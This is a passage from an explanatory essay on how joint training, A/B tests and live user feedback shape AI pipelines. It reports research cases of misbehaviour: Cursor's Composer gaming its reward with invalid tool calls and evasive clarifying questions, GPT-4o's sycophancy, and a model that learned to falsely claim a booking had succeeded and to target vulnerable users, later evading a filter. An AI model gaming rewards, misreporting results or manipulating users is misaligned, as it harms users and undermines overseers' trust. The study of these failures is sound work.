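Training the weights beat tuning the prompts by only 1.2 points on average. It took 18.7 hours on two GPUs, while tuning the prompts took 1.4 hours on one. The results varied a lot between models. On HoVer, weight training alone raised Qwen3's score by 10.4 points and Llama's by 0.7. Ziems and colleagues suggest that a weak model produces too few good rollouts to learn from, which would explain why tuning the prompts first helps.

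These numbers modestly support the first view. Joint training raises the final score, so developers have a reason to use it, but for small models, tuning the prompts gave most of the gain at a fraction of the cost. A later version of the method, which compares whole rollouts instead of matched calls and uses a different loss and more tuning, raised Qwen3's HoVer score from 71.0 to 75.3. The experiments don't include modules trained separately on their own tasks, so they can't show how much of the gain comes from training the modules together.

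Only some of the boundaries between modules disappeared in these experiments. All the modules in a program shared one set of trained weights, so an update meant for the query writer also changed the note-taker. But the program still controlled what each module received, so the query writer saw the note-taker's finished notes but never its reasoning. Drexler expected this kind of limit to last, and it survived joint training because it is in the code.

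PAPILLON has a module whose job is to withhold information, like the checker in the support pipeline. Its metric measures both leaked personal details and the quality of the reply, so training rewards withholding those details. With a metric for quality alone, training would have favoured leaking any detail that helped the outside model answer.

### Whether messages keep their plain meaning

Joint training can change the messages components pass to one another. Suppose the support classifier sometimes labels a technical fault as "billing" when the customer sounds tired, and the drafter tends to answer "billing" tickets with variant B's form. Tired customers give up on forms, so these rollouts score well, and training strengthens both tendencies. "Billing" would gradually come to mean "likely to give up", though an engineer reading the logs would still see an ordinary topic label.

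GRPO usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, which should slow this kind of drift. Ziems and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.01 for one model and 0.04 for the other. If the original classifier chose "billing" for a certain ticket 1% of the time and the trained one always does, the divergence for a one-token label is ln 100, or about 4.6. The penalty is then at most about 0.18, which is small next to an advantage of 1, so it would probably not stop a relabelling that reliably raised the score.

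Ziems and colleagues found more reassuring results when they read HoVer's messages. Before training, the query writer asked one question as a full sentence and found none of the three relevant documents. After training, it wrote a string of names, "Alex Wise Jessica Stroup Kyle Iron Fist Marvel Cinematic Universe", and found all three. The new query is less like normal English, but anyone who has used a search engine can read it. The wording changed to suit the search tool, which was not being trained.

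The note-taker's messages became more informative. One claim mentioned a field named after the football player Eli Manning. The untrained and prompt-tuned versions copied this into the notes as fact, although no retrieved article confirmed it. The trained version wrote that the search results did not mention such a field, so the query writer had a record of what was still missing.

These few examples were picked from cases where the trained program scored higher, so they can't show how often messages became harder to understand. The scores are also for whole programs, so they wouldn't show whether a module had become worse at its job in other programs.

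Swapping components would test for this directly. Engineers could keep the original classifier and drafter, and score all four combinations of old and new. In an invented example, the original pair scores 70, the trained classifier with the old drafter scores 68, the old classifier with the trained drafter scores 69, and the trained pair scores 80. The gain that depends on having both is

$$S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{classifier}} - S_{\text{drafter}} + S_{\text{neither}} = 80 - 68 - 69 + 70 = 13$$

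where each subscript names the components that are trained. Here each trained component does worse than the original when paired with an old partner, so the whole gain comes from the two having adapted to each other. If the trained components had simply become better at their jobs, each would also have raised the score on its own.

### Training an orchestrator over frozen specialists

Some developers avoid the problem of shared credit by training only one component, an orchestrator that decides which other models and tools to call.

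In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train an orchestrator at NVIDIA, starting from Qwen3-8B. They gave it web search, a code interpreter and various other language models, including GPT-5, which was much stronger than the orchestrator. The reward is zero if a rollout fails the task, and otherwise a weighted sum that accounts for cost, speed and the user's preferences among the tools.

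The table compares the trained orchestrator with the same model before training, and with GPT-5 using only the basic tools. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of hard questions from many fields, FRAMES tests factual reasoning, and TAU2-bench tests the use of software tools. In the last two rows, Su and colleagues swapped the specialist models for ones the orchestrator had not trained with.

| Orchestrator | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | TAU2-bench | Cost per task (cents) |
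|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, basic tools only | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 |
| Untrained 8B | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 |
| Trained 8B | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 |
| Untrained 8B, new specialists | 12.6 | 34.9 | 38.3 | 37.9 |
| Trained 8B, new specialists | 22.0 | 73.8 | 48.8 | 34.8 |

Training raised the scores by six to eight points and cut the cost by two thirds. Access to more models was not enough by itself. GPT-5's score on Humanity's Last Exam fell from 35.1 to 21.2 when it could also delegate to other models, because it passed most of the work to the weaker GPT-5-mini.

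The new specialists are a partial swap test. All the scores fell, including those of the untrained model, so the drop has no single clear cause and may partly reflect weaker specialists. But the trained orchestrator kept its lead over the untrained one on every benchmark, and on FRAMES the lead grew from 7 points to 39. Evidently, what it had learned also worked with models it hadn't trained with.

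The training setup probably helped. Su and colleagues gave the orchestrator a random selection of tools for each training task and varied their prices. The orchestrator also read a description of each model it could call. An orchestrator that memorized which model to call would do badly whenever that model was missing. Training a component with varying sets of other components is therefore a plausible way to keep it usable in other systems. The support company could do this by training its drafter with several retrievers.

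### Why Moonshot did not train everything together

Moonshot AI chose the same design for a much larger system. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes an orchestrator that creates sub-agents, gives each one part of the task and runs them in parallel. Training updates only the orchestrator. The sub-agents come from fixed earlier versions of the same model, and the orchestrator treats their outputs as observations, like web search results.

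The Kimi team gives unclear credit and unstable training as its reasons for not training the orchestrator and sub-agents together. Credit is unclear because the final answer can be right despite one sub-agent's mistakes, or wrong despite another's good work. If the sub-agents are frozen, only the orchestrator's decisions or chance can change the score.

The final result alone was still not enough to train the orchestrator. Its reward is

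$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

where the last term scores the final result. Without the first term, the orchestrator tended to do everything itself, which the team calls "serial collapse". Rewarding it for creating sub-agents led it to create many with no real work to do, so the second term rewards finished subtasks. The team gradually reduces both λs to zero, and by the end of training only the result counts.

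A limit on "critical steps" also encourages a useful division of work. The count for each stage is the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. If the orchestrator takes one step and three sub-agents then take 4, 6 and 10, the count is 11. Splitting the longest job into two five-step jobs lowers it to 7, but adding a fourth sub-agent with nothing useful to do would leave it at 11.

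On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the swarm scored 78.4% and a single agent 60.6%. A single agent that cleared its history when its memory filled up scored 74.9%, so most of the gap came from managing limited memory. On WideSearch, a test of collecting many facts, the swarm scored 79.0% against the single agent's 72.7% and reached a given level of quality three to four and a half times faster. Because these results compare a swarm with a single agent, they don't isolate the effect of training the orchestrator.

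Moonshot's choice counts against Shah's prediction that integrated systems will gradually replace modular ones, at least for now. The company had the resources to train everything together but kept most of the system frozen because that worked better. But its reasons are practical, and better methods of assigning credit could remove them. Evidence about other companies is also scarce. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists K2.5 as the only industrial system it reviewed whose developers explicitly say they trained the orchestrator by reinforcement learning.

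The boundaries in K2.5 also differ from those Drexler had in mind in 2019. The sub-agents are copies of one general model, and only their instructions and limited context make them narrow. The orchestrator resembles Ngo's overseer, which becomes capable by combining modules that do not change. According to the same survey, K2.5 can coordinate up to 100 sub-agents over 1,500 steps, and Moonshot reports 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for its successor, K2.6. If a subtask fails during a run, the orchestrator can assign a different one. Freezing the sub-agents does not limit this ability, because it belongs to the orchestrator, which was trained on the outcome reward.

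### Separate components that solve a shared task

A composite can be trained towards one outcome even if every component has its own weights and its own reward. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, built such a system from simple agents that trade with one another. Each agent can make one kind of change to the state of a task. At every step the agents bid for the right to act, and the winner makes its change and then "sells" the new state to the winner of the next auction. The winner's profit is

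$$U = r + \gamma\, b_{\text{next}} - b_{\text{second}}$$

where r is any immediate reward from the task, b_next is the highest bid at the next step, γ discounts later payments, and b_second is the second-highest bid at the current step, which is the price the winner pays. In a single auction with this rule, no bidder can do better than to bid what the item is worth to it.

Suppose the components of the support pipeline traded in this way, with a reward of 1 for a closed ticket and no discounting. The drafter closes 80% of tickets when it has good articles and 60% otherwise, so it will pay 0.8 for a ticket with good articles and 0.6 for one without. A retriever that finds good articles can therefore bid up to 0.8 for a new ticket. A retriever whose articles make no difference can't bid more than 0.6 without losing money, so it is outbid. The prices thus assign credit according to whether a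 retriever's articles help, which GRPO's shared reward did badly in rollout 4.

Chang and colleagues proved that if every agent has at least one identical copy, there is an equilibrium in which each agent bids the total future reward the group can expect if that agent acts now and the best agents act afterwards. The highest bidder is then always the right one for the shared task, even though each agent only has to consider its own profit on the current step.

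The copies keep the top two bids equal. Without them, the seller receives the highest bid but the buyer pays only the second-highest, so an agent can bid far too much at no cost and create a bubble. In one experiment, agents had to move along a row of states to a goal. In versions where payments didn't balance, the agent that moved away from the goal learned to outbid the one that moved towards it.

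The proof shows that a good equilibrium exists but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. For example, if two agents without copies have actions worth 1 and 2, and the first bids 100 while the second bids 0, neither can gain by changing its bid, so the worse agent keeps winning. The experiments were also small, with short rows of states, a two-room maze and rotated images of handwritten digits.

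Chang and colleagues switched which of two goals in the maze earned the reward. The trading agents adapted faster than a single network choosing among the same pre-trained skills, and fewer of their weights changed, by smaller amounts. The researchers call this suggestive evidence that the separate agents are more modular. It also fits Drexler's expectation that structured systems have their own advantages, so developers may not always have to give up boundaries to get better results.

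The group can still optimize for the shared outcome despite the boundaries, because the prices pass that outcome back to every agent. They also pass on any flaw in the metric. If variant B's form keeps 80% of customers quiet, a ticket headed to that drafter is worth 0.8, the same as a ticket headed to a drafter that solves 80% of problems.

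## Selecting deployed pipelines by live business metrics

GEPA and GRPO would need a simulated customer for the support pipeline, but a company with enough traffic can compare groups of real customers instead. In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns customers to two versions of the product, keeps each customer on the same version, and compares a metric between the groups. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the versions.

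A company's A/B tests become a selection process if it ships the better-scoring version and then tests that version against a new one. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), who worked at Microsoft, describe one such step there. Microsoft compared six designs of a "Find a home" box on the MSN Real Estate site by average revenue per user, and the best design raised revenue by almost 10%.

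The tests matter because people are poor at predicting which ideas will work. Only a third of the ideas that Microsoft tested improved the metric they were designed to improve. Microsoft also reported in 2013 that experiments on its search engine, Bing, quite often raised or lowered revenue by 1% unintentionally. A team that ships whatever scores best will keep some of these accidental gains without knowing what caused them.

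### How small an effect a test can detect

A test needs enough customers to tell a real effect from luck. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the standard formula for the number of observations in each group, or "arm":

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2 (z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here σ² is the variance of the metric and δ is the difference the company wants to detect. The two z values are about 1.96 and 0.84 if the company accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Twice the square of their sum is about 16.

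For a yes-or-no result with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p). If 70% of tickets stay closed, that is 0.21, so detecting a one-point change takes 16 × 0.21 / 0.01² = 33,600 tickets per arm. Halving the effect quadruples the number:

| Change from 70% | Tickets needed per arm |
|---|---|
| 8 points (variant B) | 525 |
| 5 points (variant A) | 1,344 |
| 1 point | 33,600 |
| 0.25 points | 537,600 |

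These numbers hold only if tickets are independent. Tickets from the same customer tend to have similar results, so each adds less information. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the standard formula gives 1,440 sessions per arm, but a method that accounts for repeat visits gives 949 users, or about 3,986 sessions. One of their real tests needed four weeks instead of one for this reason.

A small company can therefore select only for large effects. A service with a million independent tickets a week could detect a change of a quarter of a percentage point, or one ticket in 400, with slightly more than a week's traffic, plus seven days for the last results to arrive. A reviewer might notice that the wording had changed, but could not tell by reading that it kept one more customer in 400 from writing back. Forty such improvements would add ten percentage points if the effects were real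 and added up, but their measured gains tend to be too high because luck helps determine which changes are selected.

### The Bing fault

A bug in a Bing experiment gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Kohavi and colleagues explain that people had to search again to find what they wanted, and clicked more on ads because the ordinary results were so bad. Bing's executives had made share of queries and revenue per search two of their main long-term goals, so the bug would have counted as a great success by these short-term measures.

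To find a better metric, the team split the number of queries into three factors:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

An A/B test can't measure a change in the number of users, because the company decides how many go into each arm. More queries per session may mean that people are struggling, and fewer may mean that they found the answer or gave up. The team therefore made sessions per user a key part of its criterion, reasoning that satisfied users come back more often. The support pipeline's metric is ambiguous in the same way as queries per session.

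The Bing engineers knew that a bug had caused the rise, so they concluded that the metrics were wrong. A program that selected on queries or revenue would have kept the bug. The size of a gain alone also can't distinguish a fault from an improvement. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, a later book with the same title as the paper, Kohavi describes a new layout for ad titles that set off an alarm for suspiciously high revenue. The gain was real. Revenue rose 12%, or over $100 million a year in the United States alone, without significantly hurting the main measures of user experience. Such an alarm gives people a reason to look for the cause, but a quarter-point gain would never set it off.

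### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's reviewers had a warning before the company released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

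Before the launch, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Offline tests also looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". It finished the rollout on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

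The A/B test was a weak check because its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the training had rewarded. A model trained to win approval should do well on such a test even if it hasn't become more helpful. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open-source recipe for training coding assistants, has the same weakness. It trains a model on whether users accept its suggestions, then recommends deploying the new version if an A/B test shows a higher acceptance rate. The test can show that training raised the acceptance rate, but not that a higher rate still means the suggestions are more useful.

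GPT-4o is a single model, so this case provides no evidence about how components adapt to one another. The case does show that selection by live feedback can favour a version the developers didn't want, even when people approve each release.

### Training on users' responses

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, while Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates some of its models several times a day. One of them, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains Tab on which suggestions people accept.

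In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Training therefore favours showing suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of acceptance and withholding the rest. The policy gradient method, also used in GRPO, gives estimates that are valid only for outputs from the current version of the model. So before each training step, Cursor has to put the latest version in front of users, which takes one and a half to two hours.

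The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If usage stayed the same and the second figure is also a relative change, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. In that case, most of the gain came from leaving out unwanted suggestions. Drexler's view predicts this kind of narrowing when a task is bounded and its reward penalizes interruptions. But Jain presumes that the model learned to estimate whether a user would accept a suggestion. So even on this narrow task, training on people's reactions rewards a component for modeling people.

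Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor could release a new version of Composer as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

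The same training also taught Composer two ways of gaming the reward. Cursor had discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so Composer could avoid a penalty by issuing one on a task it would probably fail. These commands became more common until the engineers started counting them as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid being penalized for risky code, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. Jackson and colleagues report that editing rates would have fallen sharply if they had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

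They argue that this kind of gaming is harder to get away with in live training than in simulation, because real users want their work done and will react badly to it. As they acknowledge, this argument holds if the reward captures what users want. Both tricks worked because of a flaw in the data collection or the reward.

Meta tried to choose its signal more carefully when it set out to make the Meta AI chatbot more satisfying to use. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares possible signals by how strongly each was associated with retention, meaning that a user was still active in the second week. Heart reactions had the strongest association. When the share of a new user's messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher.

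Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart reaction, so Han and colleagues trained a model to predict hearts and used its predictions as a reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per arm, a small weight on hearts raised their rate by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both versions, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight.

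When the training gave hearts too much weight, the model also learned to end its messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often use a heart to close a pleasant conversation, so saying goodbye is an easy way to get one. The training rewarded the model for getting hearts, but the correlation between hearts and retention came from users who gave hearts for their own reasons. It doesn't show that prompting people for hearts will make them stay.

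Intercom tested its new document-ordering component on resolution rate to choose between two fixed components. At Cursor and Meta, the feedback changed the weights, so a component could learn something about people that applied beyond a single reply.

### Learning which users to target

With simulated users, researchers can study harmful versions of this training without exposing anyone to them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a positive or negative rating. After each round, the researchers trained the model towards highly rated conversations and away from low-rated ones, then collected new conversations.

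One of their four settings is close to customer support. A user asks the assistant to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the problem. The assistant learned in training to claim that the booking had succeeded, carry on as if nothing had happened, or suggest that the trip might be a bad idea.

In another setting, some users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour, such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users would reward such encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from background information in the conversation, and encouraged them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened whether or not the background information described them as gullible.

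Such targeting is hard to find by reading sampled conversations. Suppose a variant of the support pipeline affects only 2% of customers and raises the chance that their tickets stay closed by 50 percentage points. The overall score rises by one point, which an A/B test can detect with 33,600 tickets per arm. A reviewer who reads 100 conversations can expect to see about two with affected customers, and has a 13% chance of seeing none.

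Standard tests were little better at detecting bad behaviour in the experiment. Even when every user rewarded such behaviour, training often left the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity unchanged. When only 2% of users rewarded it, training made no difference to the scores.

Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the behaviour. Adding safety examples had little effect, even when they made up to three quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the filtering stopped the false claims of success, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, which was harder for the filter to detect.

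This fits the tuning-loop view of how training responds when somebody blocks one route. It doesn't show that the finished model would look for a new route by itself. But the model learned more than a single trick, because its behavior depended on the user and often carried over to settings outside its training. That gives the first view some support for components whose weights the tuner can change.

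The main weakness is that the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. They argue that the same problem can arise if even a small minority of real people react similarly, because training can find them. The experiment shows that training can exploit such a minority if one exists, but not how large it is in any product.

### Competing for an audience

In most markets, customers also choose between companies. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when an audience picks the message it prefers. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news. For each item, GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people with different personalities, who each chose between two messages. They then trained each model on the messages the majority preferred.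 In a second method, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of both messages.

They then tested each trained model against its original version, using new items, and had GPT-4o check the messages for harmful content. The second method gave these results:

| Model and task | Wins against original | Type of harm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
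| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou found that harmful behaviour became more common in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description never mentioned the material. The harms measured also included populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour.

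The relative increases can sound more dramatic than the rates. El and Zou report a 188.6% rise in disinformation for Qwen on social media, from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell while its posts became more popular, so posts can become more popular without more disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate with almost no gain in sales, which suggests that some of the false claims were a side effect of training and not the reason a pitch won.

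Human judgments gave the simulation some support. People compared pairs of product descriptions from the original and trained Llama models, and preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This confirms that the trained model's descriptions were more appealing, but not that people preferred the misleading ones.

The experiment is also simpler than the race between companies that Critch described. Each model trained once on its own more popular messages, whereas companies in a market would keep responding to one another. The experiment supports his claim that selection by an audience can favour messages that mislead it, but does not test whether competition makes this steadily worse.

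### Human approval between rounds

Companies can require a person to approve each winner before release. Approval changes what the process selects for only if the approver uses information that the metric leaves out. The Bing engineers had such information because they knew about the bug. OpenAI had its testers' impressions but gave more weight to the A/B results. It has since committed to treating problems with deception or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

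Suppose the support company's tests produce 100 winning variants, 20 of which win by discouraging customers, and a reviewer recognizes 15 of those 20. Rejecting those 15 reduces the share of bad winners from 20% to about 6% (five of 85). That is a large improvement, but the remaining five are the hardest to recognize, and later rounds build on them. The filter in the booking experiment similarly removed the lies and left the subtler steering.

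Approving each version individually becomes less practical as release cycles get faster. The Dropbox team could read six new prompts in two weeks. Composer can have almost five new versions in a day, and a reviewer can't read the changes because they are in its weights. Jackson and colleagues run automated tests before each release and watch trends such as the editing rate. Their judgement therefore goes mostly into the reward and the tests, and no person approves every version's behaviour.

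Interconnects' *How all machine learning becomes reinforcement learning* (2021) argues that a team which repeatedly deploys a model, collects data from its use and retrains it is doing something close to reinforcement learning, even if engineers retain some control. A weekly meeting that approves whichever version scored higher still fits that description, because it delays deployment but leaves the choice to the metric. A reviewer who rejects the higher-scoring version because it is tiresome for customers changes what the process selects for.

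### Users inside the loop

Dropbox's prompt search replays past employee chats, so the prompts it tries can't change what the employees asked. In a live test, each version affects the people who produce its score, and it can raise that score by changing who those people are.

Suppose the 80 customers who gave up under variant B all cancel their subscriptions, and each would otherwise have sent one ticket the next month that the pipeline couldn't solve. If the company then goes back to the original pipeline, it receives 920 tickets instead of 1,000 and still closes 700. Its score rises from 70% to 76% because it has lost customers with difficult problems.

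A new A/B test would divide the remaining customers at random, so this change would not favour either version. But many tests keep each customer in the same arm throughout, so in a long test variant B's arm would lose its difficult customers while the other arm kept them. B would then score 76% against 70% in the second month even if its form no longer discouraged anyone, and it would win the test because it had earlier driven customers away.

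Live versions also change the data that later models learn from. Interconnects gives the example of YouTube, where clicking on a topic after months away from it can bring many more videos about it into the next day's feed. What the user then watches is treated as new evidence of their interests, even though the earlier recommendation influenced it. If the support company built a simulated customer from variant B's tickets, that customer would also be slow to complain, which would affect even an offline search that used it.

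Real users are still a better check than simulated ones in some respects. Jackson and colleagues point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, and a programmer will notice when an agent stops editing code. This check works for failures that users can see and will report, but the users in the booking experiment gave good ratings because they could not see that the booking had failed.

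## Whether short-sighted components acquire long-range incentives from the outer loop

A live test can run for weeks even when the components learn from one reply at a time. Suppose the support company trains its drafter on each day's score, so the drafter gets no credit for anything that happens later. Researchers call such a component myopic.

Now one variant of the drafter sends new customers a long setup guide. The guide costs one point on the first day, because it confuses some people, and gains 0.3 points on each of the next six days, because customers who followed it have fewer problems. Daily training rejects the guide, since it registers only the lost point. A seven-day A/B test gives

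$$-1 + 6 \times 0.3 = +0.8$$

so the company keeps it. A four-day test would have shown −0.1 and a five-day test +0.2. The sums would be the same if the guide worked by putting people off writing in. Either way, the company has deployed a drafter that gives up points today for points later in the week, which its own training discouraged.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied whether learning systems acquire such incentives. The shift is a change that a system causes in its own later inputs, as when a recommender drives some of its users away. An incentive to cause a shift is hidden if the learner would not learn to cause it even with ample capacity and training. Krueger and colleagues argue that changing the learning method can reveal a hidden incentive even when the metric stays the same.

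### Population-based training

They mainly tested population-based training (PBT), which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind developed in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017). Several learners train in parallel, each with its own weights and its own settings, such as how much each training step changes the weights. At intervals, the program ranks the learners. In a common version, it replaces the weights and settings of each learner in the bottom fifth with those of a learner in the top fifth. It then changes the copied settings slightly at random, and training resumes.

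The ranking can use a metric that ordinary training can't optimize directly. For machine translation, Jaderberg and colleagues ranked learners by BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones. This raised the test score to 22.65, from 22.30 for a heavily hand-tuned baseline. On a set of 3D game levels, PBT raised average performance from 93% to 106% of the human level.

PBT therefore has an inner loop, which trains each learner on its own reward, and an outer loop, which selects among the learners. The learners compete with each other rather than working as parts of one pipeline. The equivalent in the support company would be 20 versions of the drafter, each serving its own customers, with the company overwriting the worst four every week.

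The outer loop has a limited horizon too. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points out that population based training (PBT) selects greedily, which can lower performance later in training. Like the seven-day test, PBT favours whatever looks best at the next comparison. Good hand-tuned schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of the run, and they can produce better networks than PBT does.

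### A game that myopic learners should play selfishly

Krueger and colleagues adapted the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do worse if both defect. Their learner plays against its own previous move, for these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Whatever the learner did in the previous round, defecting earns it 0.5 more reward in the current round, but cooperating earns it 1 more in the next. The inner loop used REINFORCE and gave future rewards no weight, so the learner should have defected.

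Learners almost never cooperated without an outer loop, but they often did with PBT and a large population, even though PBT ranked them only by their reward in the last round before each comparison. In tests with populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, PBT had this effect only when the population was large enough and comparisons were frequent. A large population is more likely to include an unusual learner that does well by cooperating, and frequent comparisons give PBT more chances to copy it.

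PBT had a similar effect on a simple predictor. In each round, the predictor guessed two random numbers, each with mean zero, so its best guess for both was zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them fixed the other at zero in the next round. Such a guess added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but lowered the error in the next. Ordinary training avoided these guesses, while PBT with a large population often produced them.

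These results refute the claim that a system can't favour later rewards if every learner in it optimizes only for immediate ones. They are weaker evidence about what the learners acquired. Each policy in the game was a single number that set the probability of defecting, so it couldn't contain a plan. PBT had selected a tendency to cooperate, which increased later rewards. If PBT stopped and the inner loop continued, the learner would probably go back to defecting, as learners without PBT did. If both stopped, it would keep cooperating even if someone changed the game so that cooperation no longer increased later rewards.

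### Why a single round's score was enough

PBT produced cooperation even when it compared learners after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happened because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, and is now receiving the benefit. A steady cooperator scores 0 per round and a steady defector scores −0.5. A cooperator that switches to defecting scores 0.5 once, so PBT may copy it, but its score then falls below those of the learners that kept cooperating.

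The setup guide could pass a one-day test for the same reason. Suppose a similar group of new customers arrives each day, and one variant has been sending them the guide for a week. On the day of the test, it loses one point on the new arrivals and gains 0.3 from each of the six earlier groups, so its score is 0.8 higher. The company doesn't have to measure a whole week if each variant has already served its own customers for that long.

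Krueger and colleagues ran two more experiments to separate this correlation from the effect of a longer horizon. When they used REINFORCE as the outer loop and had it add up the rewards between updates, cooperation appeared only if the time between updates was longer than one round. They also tried Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, without an outer loop. When it started with a cooperative first state and one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting, it settled on mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. Without that start, it always learned to defect.

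Both explanations require an environment where earlier actions have lasting effects. Live customers provide one, and so would simulated customers with a memory, but a search that replays stored tickets does not.

### Moving learners between environments

The researchers' remedy, "context swapping", separates a learner from the consequences of its earlier actions. They run several learners, each in its own copy of the environment, and move each learner to a different copy after every round. A learner that cooperates still loses 0.5 reward, but the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. If there are more learners than rounds between PBT's comparisons, no learner returns to the same copy before PBT ranks it.

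In both the game and the prediction task, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without PBT. The main exception was a population of 10 with a comparison after every round, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With swapping, Q-learning also did not settle on cooperation in any run.

The support company could do something similar by reassigning customers between its two variants every day. The guide would still lower its variant's result by one point, but the later gain of 1.8 points would be split evenly between the variants and cancel out, so the test would show −1. A/B tests often keep each customer on one version instead. Daily reassignment would also lead the company to reject a guide that helped people, because it hides good delayed effects as well as bad ones.

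### A news recommender that changes its audience

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. When the recommender shows a type of user an article at the top, that type becomes more interested in similar articles. Users also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interests them. They used PBT to train 20 small neural networks to predict which article a user will click, copying the weights of the more accurate networks every ten steps.

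With PBT, accuracy rose faster and the mix of users changed faster. Users' interests also changed faster, and by more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user.

More accurate recommenders might change their audience more however they were trained, so the researchers compared networks at the same accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, the networks trained with PBT caused more change than the others, but at low accuracy they caused less. These results also required simulation settings in which the audience started out roughly balanced and its make-up changed faster than its members' interests. The simulation was designed so that recommenders could change users, so it can show that networks trained with PBT do this more, but not how large the effect would be in a real service.

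Swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes when the researchers combined it with PBT. They think it is poorly suited to this environment because the copies of the audience become less alike over time, so a recommender that fits one may not fit the next. A company would largely avoid this problem if it reassigned individual customers at random, since its groups would stay alike, but not if it rotated variants between countries or large clients.

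### Recommenders rewarded for long-term engagement

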